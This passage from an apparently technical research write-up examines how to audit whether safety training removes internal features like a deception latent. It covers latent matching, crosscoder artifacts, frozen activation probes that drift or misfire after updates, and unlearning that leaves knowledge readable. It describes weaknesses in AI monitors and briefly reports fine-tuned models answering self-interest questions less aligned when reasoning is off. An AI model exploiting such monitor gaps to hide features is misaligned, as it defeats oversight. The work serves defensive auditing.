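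But the test included only people who were in both files, and an auditor can't assume that every feature survived. If the link counts give $p = 0.56$, 70% of features may have survived and the procedure found 80% of them, or all may have survived and it found 56%. *Models of linkage error for capture-recapture estimation without clerical reviews* (Dasylva, Goussanou and Nambeu, 2024) extends the model to files that each leave people out. The extension requires either a procedure that misses very few matches or a correct description of how the fields depend on each other within matches, and an auditor has neither after a real update. The original version suits a comparison of two dictionaries of one unchanged model, where every feature is still present, although a feature that has split into several latents can receive more than one true link.

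### Planting records that cannot match

Robach and colleagues estimate false links by adding fake people. They generate artificial records that preserve the combinations of values in the larger file, add them to it, and run the linkage again. Any link to a fake record must be false. If the larger file has $N_B$ real records and $N_{\text{fake}}$ fake ones, the estimated false-link rate is

$$\frac{(\text{links to fake records}) \times N_B / N_{\text{fake}}}{\text{links to real records}}$$

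Suppose an analyst adds 1,000 fake records to 10,000 real ones, then finds 12 links to fake records and 400 to real ones. Because there are ten times as many real records as fake ones, the analyst can estimate that about 120 of the 400 links are false, or 30%. Robach and colleagues took the idea from proteomics, where researchers search for matches to decoy protein sequences.

They recommend adding 10% fake records, because smaller numbers gave unstable estimates, and averaging over several runs. On the Italian survey, the method estimated that about 64% of fastLink's links were false, when the true figure was 70%, and its estimate for *FlexRL* was within a percentage point of the truth. On the American survey, it estimated about 63% for fastLink, when the true figure was 49%. Across all their tests, the estimates were off by around 15% of the true value on average. That is accurate enough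 to tell a usable linkage from a useless one, and the estimates can be made for any linkage method.

Fake latents are harder to make than fake people. A random direction with a shuffled firing pattern would be too easy to reject, because the latents that cause false links are usually related to the right one. An auditor could combine one real latent's direction with another's firing pattern, but this would break the dependence between fields that makes false links look convincing.

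Removing some true matches and counting how often a program still links those records is probably a better test. Dasanaike (2026), in *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research*, compared several linkage programs on North Carolina voter files after removing the true match for one voter in five. The programs still linked 1% to 9% of those voters to the wrong person. In a separate task, linking names in six other languages to their English forms, fastLink linked 88% of the names whose true match was missing.

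An auditor could delete a latent's known successor from the new dictionary, along with any near-duplicates and fragments, and match again. If a deception latent now matches one for heist films, that is the kind of error that would make a removed feature look present. The auditor could repeat this for a few hundred latents to estimate how often the error occurs.

### Why missed matches are harder to count

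Every false link is on the list of links, so checking a few hundred links at random gives a fair estimate of how common false ones are. A missed match could be any of the pairs that the procedure didn't link. Suppose a procedure misses 10,000 successors between two dictionaries of 65,536 latents each. Those matches lie among about 4.3 billion unlinked pairs, so a reviewer drawing unlinked pairs at random would have to read about 430,000, on average, to find one.

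Planting doesn't solve this. A fake non-match only has to look like an unrelated record, but a fake match has to differ from its partner in the way that real matches do. Generating one requires knowing how often each field changes, and so requires the m-probabilities, which are in doubt. In *Automatically Estimating Record Linkage False Match Rates*, Winkler shows how to estimate false links without training data when the matches are well separated from other pairs, but describes estimating both kinds of error as "likely impossible in situations without training data".

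Missed matches are easier to count if the reviewer samples records instead of pairs. If 30,000 old latents have no link and the procedure missed a successor for 10,000 of them, about a third of the unlinked latents in a random sample will be errors. But the reviewer still has to find each successor, and can search only by properties such as direction, firing pattern and explanation. If all of these have changed, the reviewer will miss the successor too, so this method tends to underestimate the missed-match rate.

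Two different searches can be used to estimate roughly how many matches both missed. Dasylva and colleagues describe a method for this that is based on how wild animals are counted and requires the two searches to be independent. Suppose a search by decoder direction finds 60 successors, a search by firing pattern finds 70, and 50 appear in both. The second search found 50 of the first one's 60, or five sixths. If it finds the same fraction of all successors, there are 70 ÷ (5/6) = 84 in total. The searches found 80 between them, so about four are missing. But fine-tuning that narrows a feature can change both its direction and its firing pattern. Features missed by one search would then be harder for the other to find, and the true number missing would be higher.

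### How statistical offices use clerical review

After the 2021 census of England and Wales, the Office for National Statistics ran a smaller coverage survey to estimate how many people the census had missed. A missed match between the two makes a counted person look uncounted, just as a missed match between dictionaries makes a surviving feature look removed. Shipsey and Edwards (2021), in *Quality Control and Quality Assurance Strategy for 2021 Census to CCS Person*, set out a plan to keep false links below 0.1% of links and missed matches below 0.25% of matches.

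The office used two automatic methods, one based on exact rules and one on Fellegi-Sunter scores. It accepted pairs that both methods linked. Pairs that scored between the two thresholds and satisfied no exact rule went to clerical matchers. To estimate errors among the automatic links, reviewers were to check every pair that one method linked and the other rejected, about 3,500 pairs based on the 2011 census. About 220,000 other pairs satisfied an exact rule but scored between the thresholds. The office planned to accept those and review about 20,300 of them, sampling more heavily at scores where errors were more likely.

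These samples are large because the errors are so rare. To estimate an error rate $r$ with a standard error of a fifth of $r$, a reviewer needs about

$$n = \frac{25\,(1-r)}{r}$$

randomly chosen links. That comes to about 25,000 links if 0.1% are false, but only 475 if 5% are. Feature matching will probably have error rates nearer the second figure, so an auditor can learn a lot from a few hundred reviews.

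The Office for National Statistics looked for missed matches by sampling people rather than pairs. Under its plan, reviewers would take 800 survey records that still had no match and search the whole census for each one. If they found more than 18 matches, the office would improve its candidate lists or retrain its staff, then repeat the search with another 800 records. A final sample of around 2,000 would give the estimate. The office confirms that it estimated missed matches this way once the linkage was complete, and that it gave reviewers a search screen that allowed wildcards. A separate team would also independently check about 1% of records by linking people with one of four secret birthdays to their health service records.

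Human reviewers are not a gold standard. Shipsey and Edwards expected them to make most of the mistakes, because the work is repetitive and takes a lot of concentration. Written rules help only partly, since the office could have automated any decision that a rule fully settled. Experts were to recheck about 10% of decisions, and more for new staff. Reviewers could also pass a doubtful pair to an expert, and the office had studied how long reviewers could work before their accuracy declined. In a rehearsal, reviewers got about 0.1% of household matches wrong when the households had already been matched automatically, but 2% wrong when the only connection was a person who appeared in both.

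Reviewers' accuracy also depends on what the records contain. According to the UK Statistics Authority's *Quality of admin data linkage* (2023), the clerical methods used for census linkage are less accurate on administrative data. Latents are likely to be even harder to match, because a reviewer can often tell whether two records describe the same John Smith but may be unsure whether two lists of passages about lying show the same feature.

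Review can also take too long. The UK Statistics Authority's *Census to census matching strategy 2021* (2022) reports that a search for people who had filled in the census twice produced 38.8 million candidate pairs. After the office rejected the low-scoring pairs, 930,353 remained, which was still too many to review. In the worked example for features, about 118 pairs per 100 surviving features fall in the review band, which would mean about 77,000 pairs for a whole dictionary. At two minutes each, reviewing them would take one person more than a year of full-time work.

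An auditor would therefore review all the doubtful pairs for a few safety-relevant latents and only a sample of the rest. In *Designing An Ambiguity-Aware Clerical Review Strategy*, Lam, Blanco and colleagues show that a smaller budget roughly doubled the error in their overall estimate, to 9.3%. Accuracy fell most in the middle score bands, where matches and non-matches mix, and held up well in the highest bands. If money is short, it makes sense to cut reviews of high-scoring pairs first.

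### Language models as reviewers

Researchers already use language models for much of the work of interpreting latents, and could also use them to review matched pairs. Dasanaike gave an AI agent with web search 100 matches between names in other languages and their English forms, half of them from the quarter with the linkage program's lowest confidence scores. The agent reached no verdict on about a third of the matches and was right on more than 90% of the rest. Two independent runs agreed on nearly 90% of pairs. The whole exercise cost a few dollars at most.

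This is encouraging, but the agent could look up whether two names belonged to the same person, while an auditor has nothing comparable to look up about latent 4,012. The agent's accuracy also excludes the pairs it declined to judge, many of which were obscure or ambiguous. In a feature audit, the unjudged pairs would probably include the rotated and narrowed features that the auditor most needs to settle.

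Agreement between two runs of one model is weak evidence that either is right, because both runs may make the same mistake. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) used a language model to classify other models' answers to questions on topics such as accepting human oversight. The classifier gave the same label on a second pass 98.5% of the time. It agreed with reviewers who had not seen its labels 96% of the time, even on answers that took a clear position. When an answer was based on a misreading of the question, the classifier still assigned it to one of the available categories. A model that reviews latents likewise needs a "can't tell" option.

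An auditor should also avoid using the same language model for both matching and review. If one model writes the explanations that help link two latents and later judges the link, a vague explanation such as "dishonest speech" could cause errors in both steps.

### Controls that replace the missing truth

Auditors can create test cases in which they know that the features persisted. In a same-model control, the auditor trains two dictionaries on one unchanged model, using different random seeds, and runs the whole matching procedure on them with the same thresholds and reviewers as in the real audit. The model still has all its features, so every latent in the first dictionary left without a link is an error of the method. Some of these errors come from the matching and others from a dictionary that never learned the feature, but both count as losses.

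The control counts a latent as found even if its link is false, so the auditor also needs the deletion test. The average over all latents may not apply to deception, so it is better to report the result for safety-relevant latents separately, although small numbers limit what this can establish. If all of 20 such latents keep their links, the true rate of loss could still be as high as 14% at the 95% confidence level. To learn about latent 4,012 itself, the auditor can train more dictionaries on the same model and count how many contain a match for it. If all of ten dictionaries contain a match, the true failure rate could still be as high as 26%.

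Kaplan's study shows how to build such controls into a measurement. It tracks changes in models' behaviour, but the same design can be used for features. Each of 40 model configurations answered every question twice, and the two sets of answers on self-interest differed by 0.6 percentage points on average. The 95% interval for the difference excluded zero in two of the 40 configurations, as expected by chance. When Kaplan found no change after fine-tuning, he also reported how large a change the test could have missed. An auditor who finds no loss of features should do the same.

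Any fine-tuning can change a model, so Kaplan compared models fine-tuned on harmful medical advice mainly with one fine-tuned on correct answers to the same questions. A feature auditor needs a similar second control, like the harmless update suggested earlier for crosscoders, because feature directions don't rotate in an unchanged model. The auditor can fine-tune a copy on the same amount of harmless text and confirm by steering that the deception feature still works. Any losses beyond those in the unchanged model then come from ordinary drift.

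Kaplan also varied the share of harmful training answers from 1% to 100%. An auditor could likewise plant a quirk at several strengths to find the weakest one that the procedure can follow. The auditor would need to check that the quirk took hold with reasoning both on and off. One of Kaplan's models seemed unaffected by training on 75% harmful answers when it reasoned before answering. With reasoning off, it gave the aligned answer to questions about self-interest 30 percentage points less often than the comparison model. An auditor who tested only with reasoning on would conclude that the quirk had not taken hold, and would then count a correct match as a false link.

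### A review protocol for features

In feature matching, the equivalent of clerical review is reading top-activating passages and automated explanations. Reviewers who know which latent comes from the safety-trained model and hope the training worked may see a difference where there is none. The following protocol limits that risk.

1. Before matching, write down what counts as the same feature, with examples of borderline cases. Give reviewers the categories "same", "narrowed", "broadened or merged", "different" and "cannot tell".

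2. Select every doubtful pair for the safety-relevant latents, a random sample of accepted links, and a random sample of old latents with no link. For each unlinked latent, show the best candidates by direction and by firing pattern separately, so that one changed field doesn't hide the successor.

3. Mix in pairs with known answers, such as planted features that survived and false candidates from the deletion test. Add pairs from the same-model control, so that reviewers can't assume that the model has changed.

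4. Remove latent numbers, match scores and checkpoint names, and randomise which latent appears first. Take all passages from one fixed set of text that neither checkpoint wrote, because a refusal in the model's own words would reveal which checkpoint had been through safety training. Don't tell reviewers whether the developer hopes the feature is gone.

5. Show passages from the whole range of activation, including some on which only one of the two latents fires. Two latents can share their ten strongest passages and differ on everything else.

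6. Have two people judge each pair independently, and a third settle disagreements without knowing who said what. A language model can take one of the first two places if it did not write the explanations used in matching. Run it twice with the order of the latents reversed, and have a person recheck some of its confident verdicts.

7. Publish the number of disagreements before anyone settled them, the number of "cannot tell" verdicts, and the reviewers' error rates on the known pairs.

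Reviewers' own mistakes matter because even good reviewers can distort a low error rate. Suppose 2% of links are false, and reviewers catch 90% of those but also reject 3% of the true links. They will report that 4.7% of links are false, more than twice the real figure. If the auditor can measure both of the reviewers' error rates on known pairs, they can solve $0.9t + 0.03(1-t) = 0.047$ for $t$, the actual share of false links, and get about 2%.

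## How often do current methods lose a feature that is still there?

Separate dictionaries, crosscoders and frozen probes can all lose something that the model still has, at measured rates from about 2% to about 98%. Much of that range comes from choices the auditor makes, such as the dictionary's size and how much text it is trained on.

### Separate dictionaries of one unchanged model

Paulo and Belrose in effect ran a same-model control. They trained several SAEs on the same layer of the same model, with the same text in the same order, and varied only the random seed that sets an SAE's initial weights.

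"Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features" compares dictionaries trained on the same model from different random seeds. It matches their latents by running the Hungarian algorithm twice, once on the encoder vectors and once on the decoder directions. A latent counts as shared only if both runs give it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each. With 32,768 latents on one layer of Pythia-160M, 42% were shared. With 131,072 latents on Llama 3 8B, 30% were. An auditor who trained a new dictionary on an unchanged copy of Llama and applied this rule would therefore report that about 70% of the latents had disappeared.

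The 30% overlap is specific to this setup rather than a general property of Llama. On Pythia-160M, the overlap fell when the dictionaries had more latents or could use more of them per token, and it rose with longer training. Most of these dictionaries were TopK SAEs, which keep the $k$ strongest latents on each token and set the rest to zero. SAEs trained with an L1 penalty, the term in the earlier training objective that penalizes latent activity, agreed with each other more. Previous studies of small L1 dictionaries on GPT-2 had found that more than 90% of latents were shared.

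Some of the unmatched latents were interpretable. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its written explanation scored 0.87 out of 1 for predicting where it fired. Its assigned partner in the other dictionary fired on fragments of longer words, and the similarity between the two was 0.10.

Training more dictionaries slowly recovered some of the missing latents. With nine dictionaries trained on the Pythia layer, about 35% of the latents in one dictionary still had no counterpart in any of the other eight. If every latent had the same independent 58% chance of going unmatched in each dictionary, only about 1% would have been left. So some latents must reappear in almost every dictionary and others in almost none.

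Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, measured this for individual latents. They trained 96 TopK dictionaries of 16,384 latents each on one layer of GPT-2. For each latent in one dictionary, they counted how many of the other 95 contained a decoder direction with a cosine similarity to it of at least 0.7. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of them. About 52% of latents reappeared in at least 95% of the dictionaries, while 10% reappeared in at most 5%. More training data reduced the share of these rarely reappearing latents, but it levelled off at about 8% by 10 billion tokens.

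These differences are the reason to measure latent 4,012's own reappearance rate. If it reappears in 94 of 95 dictionaries trained on the old checkpoint but is missing from several trained on the new one, something about the feature has very probably changed. Its absence after an update is almost no evidence that the feature changed if it rarely reappears even when the model stays the same.

The unstable latents in GPT-2 fired on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for the stable ones. They also responded more often to surface patterns, and the word "substring" appeared in 39% of their explanations but only 11% of those for stable latents. Deleting stable latents from the reconstruction hurt the model's predictions far more than deleting four times as many unstable ones. These results are mildly reassuring about deception, which isn't a surface pattern. But a deception latent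 may well be rare, and averages like these can hide the effect of a rare latent.

Gerasimov and colleagues also found that the unstable directions rarely reappeared individually, but together occupied much the same subspace in every dictionary. Suppose a latent in one dictionary points equally between three perpendicular latents in another. Its cosine similarity with each is $1/\sqrt{3} \approx 0.58$, so it matches none of them at a threshold of 0.7, even though the three together could rebuild it exactly. In a simulation with 32 dimensions, the 80 features that pointed in general directions reappeared almost every time, while the 20 that lay in a single plane reappeared about a quarter of the time.

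For real models this is only a partial explanation. The unstable latents' effective dimension was 59–65% of the space, compared with about 80% for the stable ones. Even the smallest GPT-2 has 768 dimensions, so the shared subspace has at least 450. Finding an old direction inside a subspace that large is weak evidence that one particular feature survived. An auditor could instead check whether a few new latents that fire on the same text as the old latent can rebuild its direction.

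### What more data and different dictionary sizes change

Two studies from October 2026 looked at whether a better choice of dictionary would solve the problem. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained reference dictionaries on 500 million tokens of activations, then trained others on a random 1%, 5% or 10% of that data with the same settings and number of steps. They used Paulo and Belrose's strict definition of a shared latent.

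On Gemma-2-2B, the dictionaries trained on 5% or 10% of the data reconstructed activations almost as well as the reference but learned noticeably different latents. The dictionary with 16,384 latents was a BatchTopK SAE, which keeps the strongest activations across a whole batch of tokens instead of a fixed number for each token. It shared 2% of its latents with the reference after training on 5 million tokens, 17% after 25 million and 29% after 50 million. A larger dictionary with an L1 penalty shared 28%, 41% and 47% at the same token counts.

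An auditor who trains the new checkpoint's dictionary on a tenth of the data to save money could therefore find that 71% of latents seem to have disappeared, even though the model has not changed. Checks on reconstruction quality would not reveal the problem.

The same study reports that 67–85% of latents had a counterpart by a looser measure, which requires only that the encoder and decoder matchings choose the same partner, however low the similarity. This is weak evidence that the paired latents represent the same feature. In one such pair, the first latent fired on words about cancer, disease and medical research, and the second on mathematical expressions and code. Two of the three example pairs also have the same latent number in both dictionaries, which is very unlikely to happen by chance, so the dictionaries probably started from the same initial weights. If so, some of the agreement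 comes from the shared starting point, and dictionaries with different seeds would agree less.

Ghosh and colleagues also prove that with enough data, two dictionaries will converge on the same features. They assume that the training objective has only one best set of features and that training finds it. At least one of these assumptions seems to fail in practice, since 8% of GPT-2 latents stay unstable after 10 billion tokens.

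Peng and colleagues are more optimistic. Under their theory, a model builds its representations from a fixed set of basic features, and a dictionary learns the most common ones first, so a larger dictionary keeps those and adds rarer ones. This fits their finding that about 70% of the directions in a 4,096-latent dictionary had matches in all five larger ones.

In a repeat of the seed test on Google's Gemini embedding model, 92% of directions matched between two seeds with a dictionary of 512 latents, 87% with 4,096 and 54% with 32,768. In larger dictionaries, more common latents were more likely to persist. With 16,384 latents or more, a randomly chosen persistent latent was more common than a randomly chosen non-persistent one 80–92% of the time.

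Mismatched settings caused further losses. Only 72% of directions matched between two Gemini dictionaries of 4,096 latents that differed in how many latents could be active at once (32 or 128). Only 26–59% matched between dictionaries of 16,384 latents trained on different text. The second result matters for safety training because it would be natural to train the old dictionary on web pages and the new one on conversations. An auditor should use the same text for both.

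| Dictionaries compared | What differed | Latents matched |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini embeddings, 4,096 latents (Peng and colleagues) | Seed | 87% |
| GPT-2, 16,384 latents (Gerasimov and colleagues) | Seed | 75% on average |
| Gemini embeddings, 32,768 latents (Peng and colleagues) | Seed | 54% |
| Pythia-160M, 32,768 latents (Paulo and Belrose) | Seed | 42% |
| Llama 3 8B, 131,072 latents (Paulo and Belrose) | Seed | 30% |
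| Gemma-2-2B, 16,384 latents (Ghosh and colleagues) | 50 million tokens against 500 million | 29% |
| Gemma-2-2B, 16,384 latents (Ghosh and colleagues) | 5 million tokens against 500 million | 2% |

All these studies use a threshold of 0.7, but for the Llama, Pythia and Gemma figures both the encoder and decoder directions must meet it, while for the others only the decoder directions must. This accounts for part of the difference between 30% and 87%.

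The original 30% was unusually low, and an auditor can do much better with a small dictionary and matched settings. But a small dictionary mostly contains common features, and an auditor looking for something as specific as deception about financial advice will probably need a large one, where matching is worst. The Gemini results also come from a model that turns a whole text into one vector, and Peng and colleagues haven't tested their theory on the residual stream of a language model, where auditors usually look.

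If the theory does hold there, an auditor could also lose a feature because it fires less often. Suppose safety training makes a deception feature fire half as often on the auditor's text. A new dictionary of the same size might then use its latents for more common features and have none for deception, even though the model still represents it. Dictionaries trained with other seeds would miss it too, so repeating the training would only make the auditor more confident in the wrong answer. A larger dictionary, or more text about deception, might recover the latent.

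### Crosscoders that misfile shared concepts

A crosscoder doesn't require matching two separate dictionaries, but it can still make a concept look unique to one checkpoint when both have it. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) traced this error to the L1 penalty on the lengths of the decoder directions and found two ways it happens.

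They call the first complete shrinkage. Consider a feature that fires at a constant strength and contributes a vector of length $a$ to one checkpoint's activations. If the crosscoder rebuilds it with length $c$, the cost is $(a-c)^2 + \lambda c$, which is lowest at

$$c = \max\left(0,\; a - \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\right)$$

Suppose that $\lambda = 0.6$ and that safety training weakens a deception feature from $a = 1$ to $a = 0.25$. The crosscoder reconstructs the feature with length 0.7 in the old checkpoint and length 0 in the new one. The relative decoder norm is then 0, so safety training appears to have removed the feature, even though a quarter of it remains. That quarter becomes part of the new checkpoint's reconstruction error.

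In the second, latent decoupling, the crosscoder uses two latents for a concept that needs only one. One latent has a decoder direction only for the old checkpoint, and the other only for the new. If they fire at the same strength $f$, the penalty is

$$f\,\|d^{\text{old}}\| + f\,\|d^{\text{new}}\| = f\left(\|d^{\text{old}}\| + \|d^{\text{new}}\|\right)$$

which is exactly what a single shared latent would cost. The reconstruction is equally good too, so nothing in the training objective favours the correct answer.

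Minder and colleagues developed a test called latent scaling to find these errors. They took latents that seemed to exist only in a chat model and checked whether the base model's activations contained them as well. For latent $j$, they looked for the multiple $\beta$ of its contribution that best fits some target vectors $y(x)$:

$$\beta = \arg\min_{\beta} \sum_x \left\| \beta\, f_j(x)\, d_j^{\text{chat}} - y(x) \right\|^2 = \frac{\sum_x f_j(x)\; d_j^{\text{chat}} \cdot y(x)}{\|d_j^{\text{chat}}\|^2 \sum_x f_j(x)^2}$$

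They computed $\beta$ for the base model and the chat model, and divided the base model's value by the chat model's. To detect shrinkage, they set $y$ to what each model's reconstruction misses when latent $j$ is left out. A ratio near 0 means that the base model really lacks the concept. To detect decoupling, they set $y$ to the reconstruction itself. A high ratio then means that other latents are already rebuilding the concept in the base model. They accepted a latent as truly specific to the chat model if the shrinkage ratio was below 0.2 and the decoupling ratio was below 0.5. In the invented example, with the two checkpoints swapped, the shrinkage ratio would be 0.25, which is above the 0.2 cutoff, so the test would catch the error.

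They trained two crosscoders, one with the L1 penalty and one with BatchTopK, on the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version. Each had 73,728 latents, with about 100 active at a time.

| Latents | L1 | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| Base model only | 1,437 | 5 |
| Chat model only | 3,176 | 134 |
| Shared | 53,569 | 62,373 |

Most of the 3,176 chat-only latents from the L1 crosscoder failed the test, while most of the 134 from the BatchTopK crosscoder passed. Two Llama 3 models showed the same pattern. BatchTopK helps with shrinkage because it doesn't penalise decoder length. It also discourages decoupling, because two latents that fire together use two of the limited places when one would do.

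The relative norm also became a better guide to behaviour. The researchers used it to rank BatchTopK latents by how specific they were to the chat model. They added the contributions of the top half to the base model's activations, then ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model. Early in a response, adding the top half closed 50% of the gap between the two models' predictions, while adding the bottom half closed 6%. In the L1 crosscoder, the bottom half closed slightly more of the gap than the top half.

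The base-only latents matter most to an auditor checking whether training removed something, but Minder and colleagues barely examined them. The L1 penalty applies equally to both models, so false removals must also be possible. They may be less common than false additions because the chat model's activations were larger, so shrinkage would more often erase the base model's side of a latent.

Some direct evidence of false removals comes from the L1 crosscoder, where 109 pairs of a base-only and a chat-only latent had nearly the same direction (cosine similarity above 0.9). About 60% of these pairs fired mainly in different contexts, so fine-tuning may have changed when the model uses the concept, but it didn't remove the concept. These pairs account for at most 8% of the 1,437 apparent removals, and they don't include cases where several latents together replaced one.

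BatchTopK found only five removals, but that doesn't prove the other 1,432 were false, because BatchTopK has its own bias toward shared latents. A shared latent that reduces each model's error by 0.6 has a total benefit of 1.2, so it is chosen over a latent that reduces one model's error by 1.0. The base-only list could therefore be missing some features that training really did remove. Choosing latents separately for each model to correct this bias produced more chat-only latents, but also more decoupling.

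An auditor could run latent scaling on base-only latents by swapping the two models, but the test could still miss a rotated feature because it measures the concept only along its old direction. If fine-tuning rotated a feature by 80 degrees without weakening it, the test would measure only 17% of its strength, and the auditor would wrongly confirm that the feature had been removed.

### Frozen probes after routine updates

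Probes don't need a dictionary, and developers already use them to monitor deployed models. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, tested what happens when the model changes and the probe does not. Duan trained linear probes on two models, Gemma-2-2B-it and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, to detect four things:

- harmful requests
- high-stakes situations
- personal information
- unsafe requests, as opposed to safe ones that merely resemble them

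Five of the twelve updates were kinds of quantization. The other seven used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original weights unchanged. There were three LoRA adapters, one for following general instructions, one for safety behaviour and one for rewriting text to remove personal information. Duan tested each adapter both as a separate add-on and merged into the model's weights. The last update was QLoRA, which trains the added weights on top of a quantized model.

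With six layers and five repeats of each probe, this gave 2,520 combinations, which Duan calls cells. Duan measured performance by AUC, the chance that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Duan counted a fall of at least 0.05 as a large drop and considered a probe unusable if its AUC was below 0.70.

Quantization caused large drops in only 1.9% of 840 cells and made no probes unusable. After LoRA, 43% of cells had large drops, and merging the added weights into the model made almost no difference. After QLoRA, 54% of cells had large drops. About 14% of probes became unusable in each of these fine-tuning groups. An auditor who counts any large drop as a loss would therefore make about three times as many mistakes as one who counts only unusable probes.

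The published intervals around these rates are fairly narrow (47–60% for QLoRA), but they were calculated as if every cell were an independent trial. All 240 QLoRA cells come from two fine-tuned models, so the rate for a third model could easily fall outside that range. Duan tested only these lightweight kinds of fine-tuning, so we don't know how well probes would work after a developer retrains all the weights.

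The probes' fragility depended on what they detected. Across all updates, probes for personal information had large drops in 57% of cells, compared with 8% for probes for unsafe requests. Personal information may be easier to lose because it depends on fine details of the text. Another possible reason is that one of the adapters dealt with personal information. But safety training left the probes for unsafe requests comparatively stable, so training a behaviour doesn't necessarily break the probe for it.

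### Drift or erasure

A probe can fail after an update for two reasons. The activations may still contain the information in a form the old probe can't read correctly (drift), or the information may be gone (erasure). A frozen probe gives the same poor score in both cases, so an auditor needs further tests to tell them apart.

Duan ran two such tests. The first trained new probes on the updated model's activations, using labelled examples. In 42 cells, the new probes recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUC. The second test needed no labels. Duan ran the same prompts through the old and new models, fitted a map $A$ from the new activations to the old ones, and applied the old probe $h$ to the result:

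$$\text{score}(x) = h\big(A\,\phi^{\text{new}}(x)\big)$$

Of 216 cells, 111 had become stale, and this realignment repaired all of them. The criterion was lenient, since a probe counted as repaired if it recovered half its lost AUC or got back above 0.70. A probe that fell from 0.95 to 0.65 would count as repaired at 0.71. The typical recovery was much better. Probes for personal information returned to an AUC of 0.85–0.86, compared with 0.86 originally, and probes for harmful requests returned to their original AUC of about 0.95. Maps fitted to shuffled pairs of prompts made the probes much worse.

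This is good evidence that drift caused most of the losses. Duan fitted one map for each model, update and layer, and used it for all four kinds of probe, so the maps weren't tuned to any one property. A map also can't restore information that the new activations no longer contain.

However, it can reconstruct a property from other features, as a new probe can. Both tests therefore show that the property is still readable, but not that the model still has the original representation or uses it. Since none of these updates was meant to erase a representation, their results don't measure how often deliberate removal succeeds.

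Realignment might also help with frozen dictionaries. An auditor could map the new checkpoint's activations back into the old space and run the old SAE on them. A latent that stopped firing only because its feature had rotated could then fire again. Duan tried realignment only with probes. The map might be inaccurate along a rare feature's directions, because common features dominate the fit.

### When the ranking survives but the threshold doesn't

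AUC measures only whether positive examples score above negative ones. A monitor also needs a threshold, and an update can make the threshold wrong without changing the ranking. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set thresholds so that probes for harmful prompts would flag 1% of harmless ones. In 18 tests on 16 pairs of released models, they then replaced the model with a later version.

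In the worst case, the false-alarm rate rose from 1% to 15%. The AUC did not change by more than 0.006 in any of the 18 tests, and all of these probes would have counted as healthy under Duan's criteria.

An update can make a fixed threshold flag far more harmless prompts even when the feature still ranks prompts in the same order. If the scores of harmless prompts follow a bell curve, a threshold 2.33 standard deviations above the average flags 1% of them. If an update raises every score, harmful prompts included, by 1.3 standard deviations, the ranking stays the same, but the threshold is now only 1.03 above the new average and flags 15% of harmless prompts. Shire and Kim found that changes in the average and spread of the scores explained most of what they saw. Of the 63 predictions from this model that they registered in advance, 90% were within a factor of 1.5 of the observed change,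 as were 77% of those where the rate had really changed.

Each of the two phases had nine tests. With a fixed threshold, the false-alarm rate at least doubled in eight tests in the first phase and two in the second, which made harmful content look more common. It fell by at least half in one test, which made harmful content look less common. All the updates were ordinary ones, but the phases used different kinds of updates and different prompt formats, so the difference between their results is hard to interpret. An auditor who counts how often a probe fires could wrongly report that a feature survived or that it was lost, and on this evidence the first mistake is more likely.

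This error is easy to fix. Resetting the threshold on stored harmless prompts brought the false-alarm rate back to its target in all nine tests of the first phase. Duan's kind of realignment did not reliably do so. With one common way of fitting the map, the ranking stayed good, but the false-alarm rate missed its target by more than a factor of 1.5 in every test in both phases. An auditor who realigns a probe should therefore reset its threshold afterwards. The bias of a latent in a frozen dictionary also acts as a threshold, so the same shift could silence the latent or make it fire on unrelated text.

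The table below lists the errors measured for each method. The figures for separate dictionaries come from unchanged models, so fine-tuning would probably increase them.

| Method | Type of error | Measured size | What the number does not cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate dictionaries, different seeds | A latent has no match although the model is unchanged | 8–70% of latents | Rotation by fine-tuning, and features that several latents represent together |
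| Separate dictionaries, unequal training data | The same | 71–98% of latents for BatchTopK, 53–72% for L1 | Different seeds, which would probably add more errors |
| L1 crosscoder | A shared concept looks exclusive to one model | Most of 3,176 chat-only latents | The 1,437 base-only latents, which are the apparent removals |
| BatchTopK crosscoder | The same | A minority of 134 chat-only latents | Real removals that the crosscoder treats as shared |
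| Frozen probe, judged by AUC | The probe loses at least 0.05 | 1.9% of cells after quantization, 43% after LoRA, 54% after QLoRA | Full fine-tuning, and updates meant to erase a representation |
| Frozen probe with a fixed threshold | The false-alarm rate at least doubles or halves | 11 of 18 tests | Narrow fine-tuning, and how many harmful prompts the probe misses |

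## Is a feature gone after unlearning or safety training?

Unlike the routine updates that Duan tested, unlearning often aims to erase a representation, and developers may hope that safety training will do the same. In most of the experiments described here, the model stopped showing the unwanted knowledge, but much of what produced it stayed in the network. The strength of this evidence depends on which sense of survival an experiment tests and whether the researchers compared the result with a model that had never learned that knowledge.

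### Forgotten classes that a probe can still read

The clearest results on whether a feature is still readable after unlearning come from image classifiers. In *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026) trained a standard image network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and applied existing unlearning methods to one class. They then froze everything below the last layer and trained a new linear classifier on its activations, using labelled examples of all ten classes. One unlearning method, which trains the network on random labels for the forgotten class, cut the network's accuracy on that class from 94% to zero, but the new classifier reached 92% on it.

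The network's last layer has one weight vector per class, and after normal training each vector points towards the average activation of its class. Unlearning mostly turned the forgotten class's vector away and left the activations clustered where they were. For an idealised network whose class averages $\mu_k$ stay fixed, Gao and colleagues prove that one common method ends with

$$w_k = -(1-\gamma)\,\mu_k, \qquad 0 < \gamma < 1$$

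so the weight vector for the forgotten class $k$ points in exactly the wrong direction. They also ran the methods with every layer except the last one frozen. On CIFAR-10, accuracy on a single forgotten class still fell to 0.01% or less. These networks represent the class exactly as they did before, and a test of outputs alone would pass all of them.

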